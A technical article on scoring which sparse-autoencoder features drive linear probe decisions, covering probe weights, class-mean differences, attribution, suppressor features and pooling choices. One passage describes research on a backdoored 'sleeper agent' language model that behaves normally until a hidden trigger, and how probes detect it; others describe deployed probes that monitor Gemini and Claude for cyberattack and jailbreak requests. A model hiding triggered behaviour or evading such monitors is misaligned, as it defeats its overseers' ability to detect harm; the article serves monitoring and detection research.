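# Scoring which learned features drive a classifier's decisions: probe weights, class-mean differences and attribution

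## What it means for a feature to drive a decision

Feature scoring assigns each of a neural network's learned features a number for how much a classifier's decisions depend on it. The classifier is usually a **probe**, a simple model (most often a logistic regression) that researchers fit to the internal states of a much larger network. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks those internal states into thousands of parts that people can try to interpret one by one. The scores can help show, for example, whether a probe that flags dangerous requests responds to the danger or only to technical vocabulary.

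Several scores are in use, and they can rank the same features quite differently, partly because "drive" can refer to at least three relations between a feature and a decision.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the **activation**, which feeds into later layers. Activations often have thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom corresponds to a recognisable concept because it typically helps represent many unrelated ones.

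A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns x into a list of feature values z, and its decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of the original activation:

z = σ(Ex + e),  x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, e and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry zⱼ is the value of one **feature** on the input. Column j of D is the feature's **decoder direction**, the vector the feature adds to x̂ for each unit of zⱼ. The **reconstruction error** is x − x̂, the part of x that the features do not reproduce.

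*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes the standard training objective. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values, so training favours accurate reconstructions with few active features. Designers typically fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to match, with no real gain in sparsity.

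Researchers name a feature only after it has been learned, based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that a coherent name is no evidence that the network uses the feature causally. A low reconstruction error does not establish causal use either, since an SAE may reproduce the activations well and still miss the computation that produced them.

A linear probe on SAE features computes a weighted sum plus a constant, the **logit**:

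s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the logit s into a probability. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and constant b so that these probabilities match the known labels of a set of examples. A probe can also take the raw activation x as input. A feature then affects the logit indirectly, to the extent that its decoder direction aligns with the probe's weight vector.

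The usual measure of a probe's performance is the **AUROC**, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two positive examples score 3 and 1 and two negative examples score 2 and 0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC requires no decision threshold, and it can be computed from a single feature's values as well as from a probe's logits.

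### Three questions about one feature

Suppose a language model reads restaurant reviews and drafts the owner's reply, which opens with either an apology or thanks. A researcher labels one- and two-star reviews as dissatisfied and fits a linear probe to predict this label from the model's SAE features. One feature fires on complaints about the food, another fires on mentions of the visit date, and a third activates more strongly on longer reviews.

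A feature carries **label information** if its values are distributed differently in the two classes. Complaints about food clearly differ between satisfied and dissatisfied guests. Dates may differ too, if dissatisfied guests take more care to record when they came. Label information depends only on the data, so a table of feature values and labels is enough to establish it, without a probe or the model's replies.

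**Probe reliance** is a property of the fitted probe. The probe relies on a feature if changing that feature's value, with all other features fixed, changes the logit. For a linear probe, this means the feature has a non-zero weight. A probe may rely on a feature that has no label information, such as review length. Suppose that long reviews contain more complaints about food simply because they contain more of everything. Length is then unrelated to the rating, but a negative weight on length still improves the probe because it corrects the complaint feature for the size of the review.

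Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example of this situation in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The first feature equals the label minus a second feature, and the second feature is independent of the label. The sum of the two recovers the label exactly, so the best linear classifier gives both the same weight. The second feature is called a **suppressor** because it carries no label information itself but gets weight for cancelling noise in another feature. In a medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A good model still has to adjust for age, because normal blood pressure varies with age.

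The bare example also shows that the word "use" is ambiguous. Editing the suppressor's value while holding the first feature fixed changes the classifier's output. If the suppressor changes at its source, however, the first feature changes with it, the two effects cancel, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". The definition of probe reliance above follows the first reading, in which one value changes and the rest stay fixed. This makes the term precise, but reliance on a feature no longer implies that the feature carries information about the label.

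**Model use** concerns the network's own output, in this case the choice between an apology and thanks. The model uses a feature if changing that feature inside the network changes the output. The date feature could fail this test even though it differs between the classes and has a sizeable weight in the probe, because removing it may leave the model just as likely to produce an apology. Barez and colleagues describe such information as left over from earlier processing, present in the activation but without effect on later computation.

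Evidence of model use therefore requires an intervention. **Ablation** sets a feature to zero or to its average, while **steering** adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) proposes a demanding criterion for success, called intervention faithfulness. After an intervention shifts the quantity that the network represents, the output should match the correct output for the new quantity, not merely change. The distinction between probe reliance and model use matters in practice, because *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that the two differ in real language models.

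Which question to ask depends on what the score is for. The purposes that Haufe and colleagues list include discovering new associations in data, diagnosing models and finding targets for intervention. Discovery calls for measuring label information. Auditing a probe for a forbidden cue calls for measuring probe reliance, although a suppressor may make the result harder to interpret. Trying to change what the underlying model does calls for measuring model use. None of these three measures shows what an intervention would do in the outside world. For example, changing an applicant's file may lead a bank's model to approve a loan without making repayment any more likely.

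### Two roles for a probe

We first have to specify which decision we mean. In some systems the probe is the classifier. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fitted probes to the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can trigger a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate text. This approach is attractive because the model already computes the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

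In such a system, changing one of the probe's weights would change the decision for some requests, regardless of what Gemini itself would have done with the same features while composing an answer. The weights can also play only a partial role. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and a separate language model decides the cases in between. The cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used that model for less than a tenth of the inputs. For those inputs, the probe's weights determine only that the language model will decide.

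Anthropic uses probes in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with separate fine-tuned classifiers, and reports better robustness against jailbreaks with less compute. Anthropic also extended its probes to detect more signs of high-risk behaviour after analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. The probes on Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 take raw activations as input, not SAE features, so explaining their decisions in terms of features requires an extra translation step. This step is harder for Gemini because the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is non-linear and has no single weight per direction.

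In other studies, the probe classifies a model's activations, but the model does not use the probe to produce its output. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. The researchers took prompts in which the assistant answers either yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. They then scored new inputs by projecting their activations onto the resulting direction. These scores separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although the fitting prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

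The model would have behaved the same way if nobody had computed the detector's direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the detector's success to the large distance between the two groups of activations, which can be separated along many directions. This is not a problem for a safety filter, whose purpose is detection, and Barez and colleagues accept it for that purpose. But this means that a near-perfect AUROC does not show which features caused the behaviour.

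In an online discussion of SAE-based probes, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier, whose direction nobody examines, should count as a baseline without interpretability. He thinks a fairer test of SAEs would let people include or exclude a probe's features based on their meaning. His example is a classifier of short biographies that had learned to use gender as a spurious cue. With SAE features, the cue could be removed without any labelled data that isolated gender. Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on this task, which makes the result less impressive than it first appeared. Excluding features this way still depends on finding the ones through which the unwanted cue enters the probe, and scores are used to find them.

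### Three scores and what they measure

The names of the three scores are not standard, and a 2026 protein-screening project listed all of them as future improvements without defining them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses "probe variants" in a narrower sense, where variants differ only in whether the probe is linear and in how many probes share a layer. The definitions below are working definitions.

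A **per-variant probe weight** is the coefficient wⱼ that one variant of the probe gives to feature j. Variants differ in layer, pooling rule (how the probe combines token positions), regularisation strength (the penalty on large weights) and other fitting choices. If a weight changes sign whenever the penalty changes, it describes little beyond one fitted probe.

The **difference of means** is a feature's average value over the positive examples minus its average over the negative ones. It involves no probe, and it can be visualised by plotting the difference for each feature. The sleeper-agent detector uses the same subtraction, which gives a direction when applied to whole activations and one number per feature when applied to SAE features.

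An **attribution** assigns part of one output to one feature. For a linear probe, the natural choice is wⱼ(zⱼ − rⱼ), the weight times the feature's difference from a reference value rⱼ, such as its overall average. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, a weight is a global score because it describes the model as a whole, while an attribution is a local score because it also depends on the input.

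**Per-fold attribution** repeats this calculation within cross-validation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) follows the usual cross-validation procedure. It splits the data into five parts, or folds, with similar class proportions, fits the probe five times, each time on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and reports the average AUROC. Per-fold attribution also keeps the feature scores from each round, averaged over the held-out examples, to show whether the same features score highest each time. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly derives a separate direction from the probe weights in each training fold, but uses these directions to intervene on the model rather than to rank features.

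The three are connected because, for a linear probe, the gap between the average logits of the two classes equals the sum, over all features, of weight times difference of means. A feature with a weight of 2 and a difference of 0.5 contributes 1 to this gap. A suppressor with a weight of −3 and a difference of zero contributes nothing to the gap, but it shifts the logits of individual examples. It gets its weight because these shifts narrow the spread of logits within each class.

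| Score | What goes into it | Label information | Probe reliance | Model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-variant probe weight | Coefficients of one fitted variant | No, since suppressors also earn weights | Yes, for that variant | No |
| Difference of means | Feature values and labels | Yes, where the averages differ | No | No |
| Per-fold attribution of the probe's logit | Coefficients and held-out feature values, fold by fold | No | Yes, including its stability | No |
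| Per-fold attribution of the model's output | The model's gradients and feature values, fold by fold | No | No | An estimate, subject to ablation or steering |

A feature can carry label information even when its class means are equal, because it may vary widely in one class and hardly at all in the other around the same average. Guo and colleagues class both mean differences and probe coefficients as observational, because they depend only on the activations and targets that occur in the data. A gradient of the model's own output estimates how the output would respond to a small edit of the activation, which such data do not show. This estimate is local, and a large edit, such as removing a feature completely, can have a different effect.

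## Building the feature table and fitting the probe

Every score starts from a table with one row per example, one column per SAE feature and a column for the labels. Building the table involves choosing a layer, a way to combine token positions and a scale for each column. Fitting a probe to it also involves choosing which columns to include and how heavily to penalise large weights. Some of these choices barely change the AUROC but change how the features rank.

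### Layer and pooling

Researchers often try several layers and keep the one where probes classify best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this with probes on raw activations and chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, though the margin over other layers was slim. An SAE is typically trained on one layer, so feature 500 at layer 16 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 20. Comparing weights across layers therefore requires matching the features first.

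Each feature has twenty values in a twenty-token text, and a pooling rule reduces them to one. If the complaint feature from the restaurant example fires at 4 on one word in the middle of a twenty-token review and is zero elsewhere, last-token pooling records 0, mean pooling 0.2 and maximum pooling 4. For the same contribution to the logit, the probe weight must be twenty times larger under mean pooling than under maximum pooling. In a forty-token review with the same complaint, the mean drops to 0.1 and the maximum stays at 4, but longer reviews give every feature more chances to reach a high maximum.

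Last-token pooling is the usual convention, and the last position can draw on everything before it, but the last token is often punctuation. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature that reached an AUROC of 0.82 while firing mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space.

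In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared last-token and mean pooling with 20-feature probes on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with mean pooling in all eight models. The comparison is not fully matched, because the means covered at most 64 tokens, while the last tokens came from texts of up to 128 tokens.

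Maximum pooling suits features that fire on a single informative word, and Anthropic used it in an earlier classifier built on SAE features. Attention pooling lets the probe learn how much weight to give each position. This can improve classification, but the position weights change with every input, so a feature no longer has one fixed weight in the logit.

### Scale

SAE feature values have no common unit. One feature may fire at around 50 and another at around 0.5, regardless of which is more informative. If a researcher multiplies a feature's column by 10 and refits an unpenalised probe, the feature's weight shrinks by a factor of 10, its difference of means grows by the same factor, and every example's logit stays the same. The feature therefore falls in a ranking by weight and rises in a ranking by difference of means, although the data contain the same information. The product of the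 two scores, which is the feature's contribution to the gap between the two classes' average logits, does not change.

A penalty makes the fit itself depend on feature scale. Penalised fitting minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on large weights, which is λΣ|wⱼ| for an **L1 penalty**, λΣwⱼ² for an **L2 penalty**, and a mixture of the two for an **elastic net**. λ sets the penalty's strength. Multiplying a feature's values by ten lets it make the same contribution with a tenth of the weight, which reduces its penalty to a tenth under L1 and a hundredth under L2. The probe therefore tends to rely more on features with large values.

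Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary units, but it favours rare features. If a feature is always 0 or 1 and fires on a share p of the examples, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a feature that fires on half the examples and about 0.1 for one that fires on 1% of them, which is three examples in a table of 300. Standardising therefore scales up the rare feature five times as much.

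*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) shows that the balance of ones and zeros in a binary feature affects its weight under L1, L2 and elastic-net regularization. Dividing by the standard deviation under L2, or by the variance under L1, reduces this effect but makes the estimates more variable. For the elastic net, no rescaling of the features removes the effect, so the penalty on each feature has to change instead. SAE features are not binary, but they are zero on most inputs, so a similar bias is likely. Kantamneni and colleagues tried making them binary by replacing each pooled value with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, but their probes got worse.

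### Why the penalty chooses the weights

With 12,000 features and 300 labelled examples, giving each example a chosen logit means solving 300 linear equations in 12,000 unknowns. If the rows of the feature table are linearly independent, solutions exist for any labels, even random ones, and they form a space of about 11,700 dimensions. Many features never fire in so small a sample, but enough usually do to separate the classes perfectly. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe's features carry information about the labels.

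Without a penalty, the weights also have no finite optimum, because once the probe classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights moves every probability closer to its label and lowers the loss. A penalty stops this growth and selects among the many solutions. L1 typically leaves at most as many non-zero weights as there are examples, while L2 spreads small weights over every feature that helps.

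Two equally predictive features show how much feature scale affects the weights. Suppose that a cold-food feature is 1 and a slow-service feature is 2 on every dissatisfied review, and that both are 0 on satisfied reviews. A gap of 4 between the logits of the two classes then requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 4. The table gives the weights that produce this gap with the smallest penalty, before and after rescaling both features to equal 1 on dissatisfied reviews.

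| Penalty | Cold food and slow service, original values | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 0 and 2 | Any non-negative pair that adds up to 4 |
| L2 (sum of squared weights) | 0.8 and 1.6 | 2 and 2 |
| Elastic net (the two sums added) | 0.6 and 1.7 | 2 and 2 |

All these probes give identical logits on such reviews, so we cannot use accuracy to choose between them. However, the attribution to slow service would be the whole gap of 4 under L1, 3.2 under L2, and half the gap under L2 after rescaling. A zero weight under L1 may mean only that another feature made the same contribution to the logit with a smaller penalty. SAE dictionaries can contain many such overlapping features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes feature splitting, in which the dictionary distributes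 one concept over several features.

An L1 penalty suits the hypothesis that only a few features encode any one concept, and it produces a short list of features. The squared term in an elastic net shares weight among correlated features, so the list is longer but depends less on small differences between near-duplicates.

### Preselection and penalty strength

Many pipelines shrink the table before fitting. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the k features with the largest absolute difference between class means in the training data. This rule takes little compute and removes thousands of columns that could separate the examples by chance, but it depends on the scale of each feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the same rule and warn that it may select a feature with large values that separates the classes poorly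 over one with small values that separates them well. They cite earlier results showing that normalising the differences helps when k is below 32. They kept 1,024 features and did not normalise.

This kind of preselection also excludes suppressors. Review length has the same average in both classes, so it ranks near the bottom and the probe can't use it to correct the complaint feature. It then has no weight because it was left off the shortlist, not because of the fit. Two other rules avoid the problem of units. The F-statistic compares the squared difference of means with the spread inside each class. Mutual information, which Delisle and Tan used, measures how much knowing whether a feature fires reduces uncertainty about the label. Both rules score each feature separately, so they can still exclude a suppressor.

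Researchers usually choose the penalty strength by fitting the probe at several strengths and keeping the one with the best AUROC on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten strengths across ten orders of magnitude. They set aside 20% of the examples for validation when they had more than 128, and used six-fold cross-validation when they had 13 to 128. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reuses their 113 tasks and selection rule, tries eleven strengths including zero, and refits the probe at the best strength on all the training data. The feature shortlist and the scaling must come from the training part of each split, as they did in Delisle and Tan's experiments, and related examples must stay on the same side of the split. AUROC measures only classification performance, so two strengths can tie even if one keeps 15 features and the other keeps 80.

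Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the strength in advance instead of tuning it, to simulate a monitor with too few positive examples to set any aside for validation. With one to ten positives, training on all available negatives raised the AUROC over balanced training by 0.045 for spam detection and 0.055 for honesty detection, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. They weighted the loss so that the more numerous negatives did not dominate training. The difference of means remains unreliable even with extra negatives, because the average of the positive class still comes from the same few examples.

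A pipeline run on the small model Gemma 2 2B shows the steps together:

1. Write 64 pairs of sentences, one about AI or computers and one about a comparable human activity.
2. Record the values of about 16,000 SAE features on the last token at layer 16.
3. Keep the 2,000 features with the highest F-statistic.
4. Fit an elastic net, with five-fold cross-validation to choose the strength and the mix of L1 and L2.
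5. List the features with non-zero weights.

Cross-validation selected pure L1 regularization, and 82 features remained. The probe classified every training sentence correctly and reached 88.5% accuracy on validation data, consistent with 23 correct answers out of 26. The feature with the largest weight was labelled as references to innovation and technology, which makes sense. The feature with the eighth largest was labelled as fortune cookies and superstitions. Reading the labels makes such an entry easy to spot, but isn't enough to determine whether the label is wrong, the feature stands in for something else, or the probe has fitted a chance pattern in about a hundred sentences.

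### SAE features against raw activations

A readable probe may still be a poor classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 binary datasets, including sentiment, spam, grammar and news headlines. The SAE probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions, mostly on 16 or 128 features. The ordinary probes used raw activations and included L2-penalised logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

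For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the candidates. This measures what SAE probes add to the baselines, and it prevents a large collection of SAE variants from winning through lucky test results.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected interpretable features to help more under harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance. In another test, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This made validation unreliable, so they compared a 128-feature SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found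 no advantage.

The SAE probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes with maximum pooling beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. Adding attention-pooled probes on raw activations to the baselines reduced the max-pooled SAE probes' share to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues had reported an advantage for SAE classifiers over last-token baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups examined pooling. A proper test would also have to match the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

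The most favourable result for SAE features came from a grammar dataset with many wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than a 128-feature probe did, and the 128-feature probe agreed with them more often than logistic regression on raw activations. But the logistic regression probe could also help find the labelling errors, so finding them did not require an SAE.

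Work from 2026 has done more to measure and explain the gap than to close it. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, probes on 20 mean-pooled features were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than probes on the full mean-pooled activation, and using 100 features narrowed the gap to between 1 and 4 points. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, which rules out noisy labels as the cause. Supervised probes on these activations reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE architecture. Unlike the SAEs, the probes were trained on the true feature firings, so some gap is expected.

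It may be worth losing a few points of accuracy to get weights that people can inspect. But those weights explain the SAE probe, not the more accurate probe on raw activations.

### Reconstruction error and massive activations

The reconstruction error is one source of the gap. For a probe with weight vector v on the raw activation x, the logit splits into three parts:

v·x + b = Σ zⱼ(v·dⱼ) + v·(x − x̂) + constant

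Here dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j. Each term in the sum is one feature's share, and the middle term is the evidence the probe takes from the reconstruction error, which can't be credited to any feature. A probe fitted only to the feature values has no direct access to this evidence. It may miss the evidence or put extra weight on features that correlate with it, which makes those features look more important than they are.

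A separate probe fitted to the reconstruction error, x − x̂, shows whether the SAE has dropped label information. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on held-out data means it has. For a probe on raw activations, an attribution table can list this error as a separate row. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction also deletes the error, so the measured effect combines the edit with the deletion. Adding the error back to the edited reconstruction avoids this.

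The share of variance that an SAE explains is a poor guide to how much evidence it has lost, since a direction with little variance can still separate the classes. Delisle and Tan found that **massive activations**, unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, give another reason to distrust this measure. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, positions that draw attention from other tokens. As a result, the first principal component (PC1) alone can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

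When PC1 holds most of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it almost perfectly gets a high score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. For example, if PC1 holds 99% of the variance and the SAE leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained, it has lost 20% of the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The problem is much smaller in several public collections of SAEs, but the losses can still be large. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, next to the layer that Kantamneni and colleagues probed, the public SAEs missed 23% to 39% of the variance outside PC1.

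Massive activations also make some feature rankings irreproducible. Many different sets of features can rebuild PC1 equally well, and each training run produces a different set. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a separately trained SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. When they removed PC1 before training the SAE and added it back to the output, the share of top-50 features that recur across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking worked about as well and needed no retraining.

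Removing PC1 changed sparse probing far less. With 20 mean-pooled features, average accuracy shifted by less than one percentage point in each of the eight models. Probes on raw activations did equally well without PC1, so PC1 evidently carried little label information for these four tasks. With last-token pooling, however, removing PC1 raised accuracy in the small model Pythia-160M from 55.9% to 61.8%.

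These probes used features chosen by mutual information, which depends on whether a feature fires, not how strongly. The result therefore does not show that the difference-of-means rule is safe, because that rule favours large values and could admit more of the unstable features. Leaving the first token out of the pooling is an easy precaution, but it does not work for every model. It cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

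## Reading probe weights and comparing them across probe variants

Fitting a probe gives every feature in the table a weight, so weights are the easiest scores to obtain. In a logistic regression, the weight wⱼ is the change in the logit when feature j rises by one unit and all other features stay the same. This multiplies the odds (the probability of the positive class divided by that of the negative class) by e to the power wⱼ. With a weight of 0.7, one more unit of the complaint feature roughly doubles the odds that the guest was dissatisfied. The change in probability depends on the starting point, so a review at 50% moves to 67%, while one at 95% moves only to 97%.

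Most difficulties with reading weights come from the condition that all other features stay the same, which is easy to overlook. A feature for complaints about food and a feature for complaints about cold food usually rise together, so changing only one of them gives a combination that reviews rarely have.

### Weights and spread

SAE features have no common unit, so a ranking by raw weight partly reflects which features take small values. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives the **standardised weight**, which is how much the logit typically changes as that feature varies across the data. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 20 has a standardised weight of 2, while a feature with a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a standardised weight of only 0.3. If the researcher divided each feature by its standard deviation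 before fitting, the weights are already standardised, and multiplying again would count the spread twice.

Standardised weights describe the dataset as a whole, so they understate how much a rare feature matters when it fires. For example, a feature that fires at 1 on 1% of inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a weight of 4 becomes a standardised weight of 0.4. But on the inputs where the feature fires, it can move the probability from 12% to 88%. For a monitor that looks for rare events, it makes sense to also list the weight times the feature's average value when active.

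### Projecting a raw-activation probe onto features

The probes on Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 take raw activations as input, so they have no weight per feature. For a linear probe with weight vector v, we can get one from the earlier decomposition of the logit, which multiplies each feature value zⱼ by v·dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's decoder direction. We can call v·dⱼ the **induced weight** of feature j and use it in place of wⱼ. Adding t units of dⱼ to the activation changes the probe's logit by exactly t(v·dⱼ), however poor the reconstruction is. The logit of an unedited input is harder to explain because part of it comes from the reconstruction error. If the average logits of the two classes differ by 4 and the feature terms account for 3, the remaining quarter of the difference comes from that error, and no ranking of features can explain it.

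The decoder direction is the right one to use here because it is what the feature adds to the activation. The SAE's encoder direction helps determine when the feature fires and can differ from the decoder direction.

Induced weights are almost never exactly zero. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so even an unrelated feature gets a small induced weight. A ranking therefore needs a cut-off, such as the size of the induced weights that random directions would get.

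### Filters and activation patterns

Standardising does not solve the problem of suppressors. Consider two features,

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d

where s now stands for the signal that determines the label and d for a distractor independent of it. In the restaurant example, x₁ could be the complaint feature, which rises with both dissatisfaction and review length, and x₂ the length feature. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). If s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4, the standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ are about 2.2 and 2. The standardised weights are then 2.2 and −2, and a feature with no label information looks almost as important as the one that carries all of it.

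In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) discuss this example for brain recordings and warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. They call the weight vector a **filter** because it specifies how to combine the measurements to extract the signal. An **activation pattern** instead specifies how strongly the extracted signal appears in each measurement.

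For a probe with one output, the pattern is the covariance of each feature with that output, divided by the output's variance. We can compute these covariances by multiplying the features' covariance matrix by the weights. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is also 4:

- For x₁: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- For x₂: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The output, s, has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided that the part of the data the output does not explain is uncorrelated with the output. For a probe on raw activations, the corresponding score for each SAE feature is its covariance with the probe's logit, which can be computed without induced weights.

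An uninformative feature can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, the class averages differ in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, while the weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

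The sign of a weight can mislead too. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) shows that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector. If the distractor entered x₁ with the opposite sign, so that x₁ = s − d, the best weights would be (1, 1). The weight of x₂ would change from negative to positive, although x₂ is unrelated to the label in both cases.

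### When to read the weight

The pattern is the right score for finding which features carry the evidence that the probe extracts, but not for finding what the probe does with a feature. Raising x₂ by one unit while x₁ stays fixed lowers the output by one unit, so the probe depends on x₂. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero changes the output to s + d and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive this contrast for a more general two-feature problem with Gaussian noise. The pattern gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero, but setting its weight to zero or shuffling its values makes the predictions worse whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, so these two tests give it a non-zero score. Wilming and colleagues treat the non-zero scores as a flaw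 because they want "important" to imply a statistical association with the label. But a non-zero score is correct for an auditor who needs to know whether a probe uses review length.

A suppressor also poses a different risk from a spurious cue. *Feature salience (2026)* notes that a model trained to suppress unwanted variation does not necessarily perform worse on data without the suppressor. If d is always zero in new data, x₁ equals s, and the probe still returns the right value. The probe gets worse if x₂ varies for a new reason that does not affect x₁, because it then subtracts variation that x₁ does not contain.

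Patterns also depend on how well the probe works. Suppose a penalty shrinks the second weight, so that the weights are (1, −0.5). The output is then s + 0.5d, and its covariances with the two features are 3 and 2. The suppressor now scores two-thirds as high as the informative feature. These scores describe the probe correctly, because its output still contains half of the distractor, but they don't show that x₂ carries label information. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

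Using the covariance with the label instead of the output makes the score zero again, and amounts to comparing class means. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reject this substitution in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* when the aim is to explain a model. The label reflects only the ground truth, so the result explains the task and could be the same for a good probe and a bad one.

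### How misleading weights are in practice

In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, weights did much worse than patterns. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 examples with 64 channels, and the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The researchers fitted logistic regressions and compared the results with the true location of the signal:

| Score | Correlation with the true pattern |
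|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from these weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped, but all three sets of weights were still large in a region that contained only the distractor. These large weights were so stable across the 100 datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Consistent weights are therefore no evidence that a feature carries label information. L1 did not solve the problem either, because a sparse probe may need a suppressor as much as a dense one does.

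Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) object in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that these examples have unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one epilepsy patient, added an artificial signal to some channels, and varied its strength and the number of channels that received it. Channels without the signal ranked high mainly when the signal was weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. Tests of one channel at a time also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong. The researchers conclude that weights can be trusted for some datasets, but that it is hard to tell which ones.

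The two results are compatible, because cancelling noise helps a probe less when the signal is strong. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlations between channels, and those correlations create suppressors. Their result therefore gives only limited reassurance about SAE probes, whose features can be strongly correlated.

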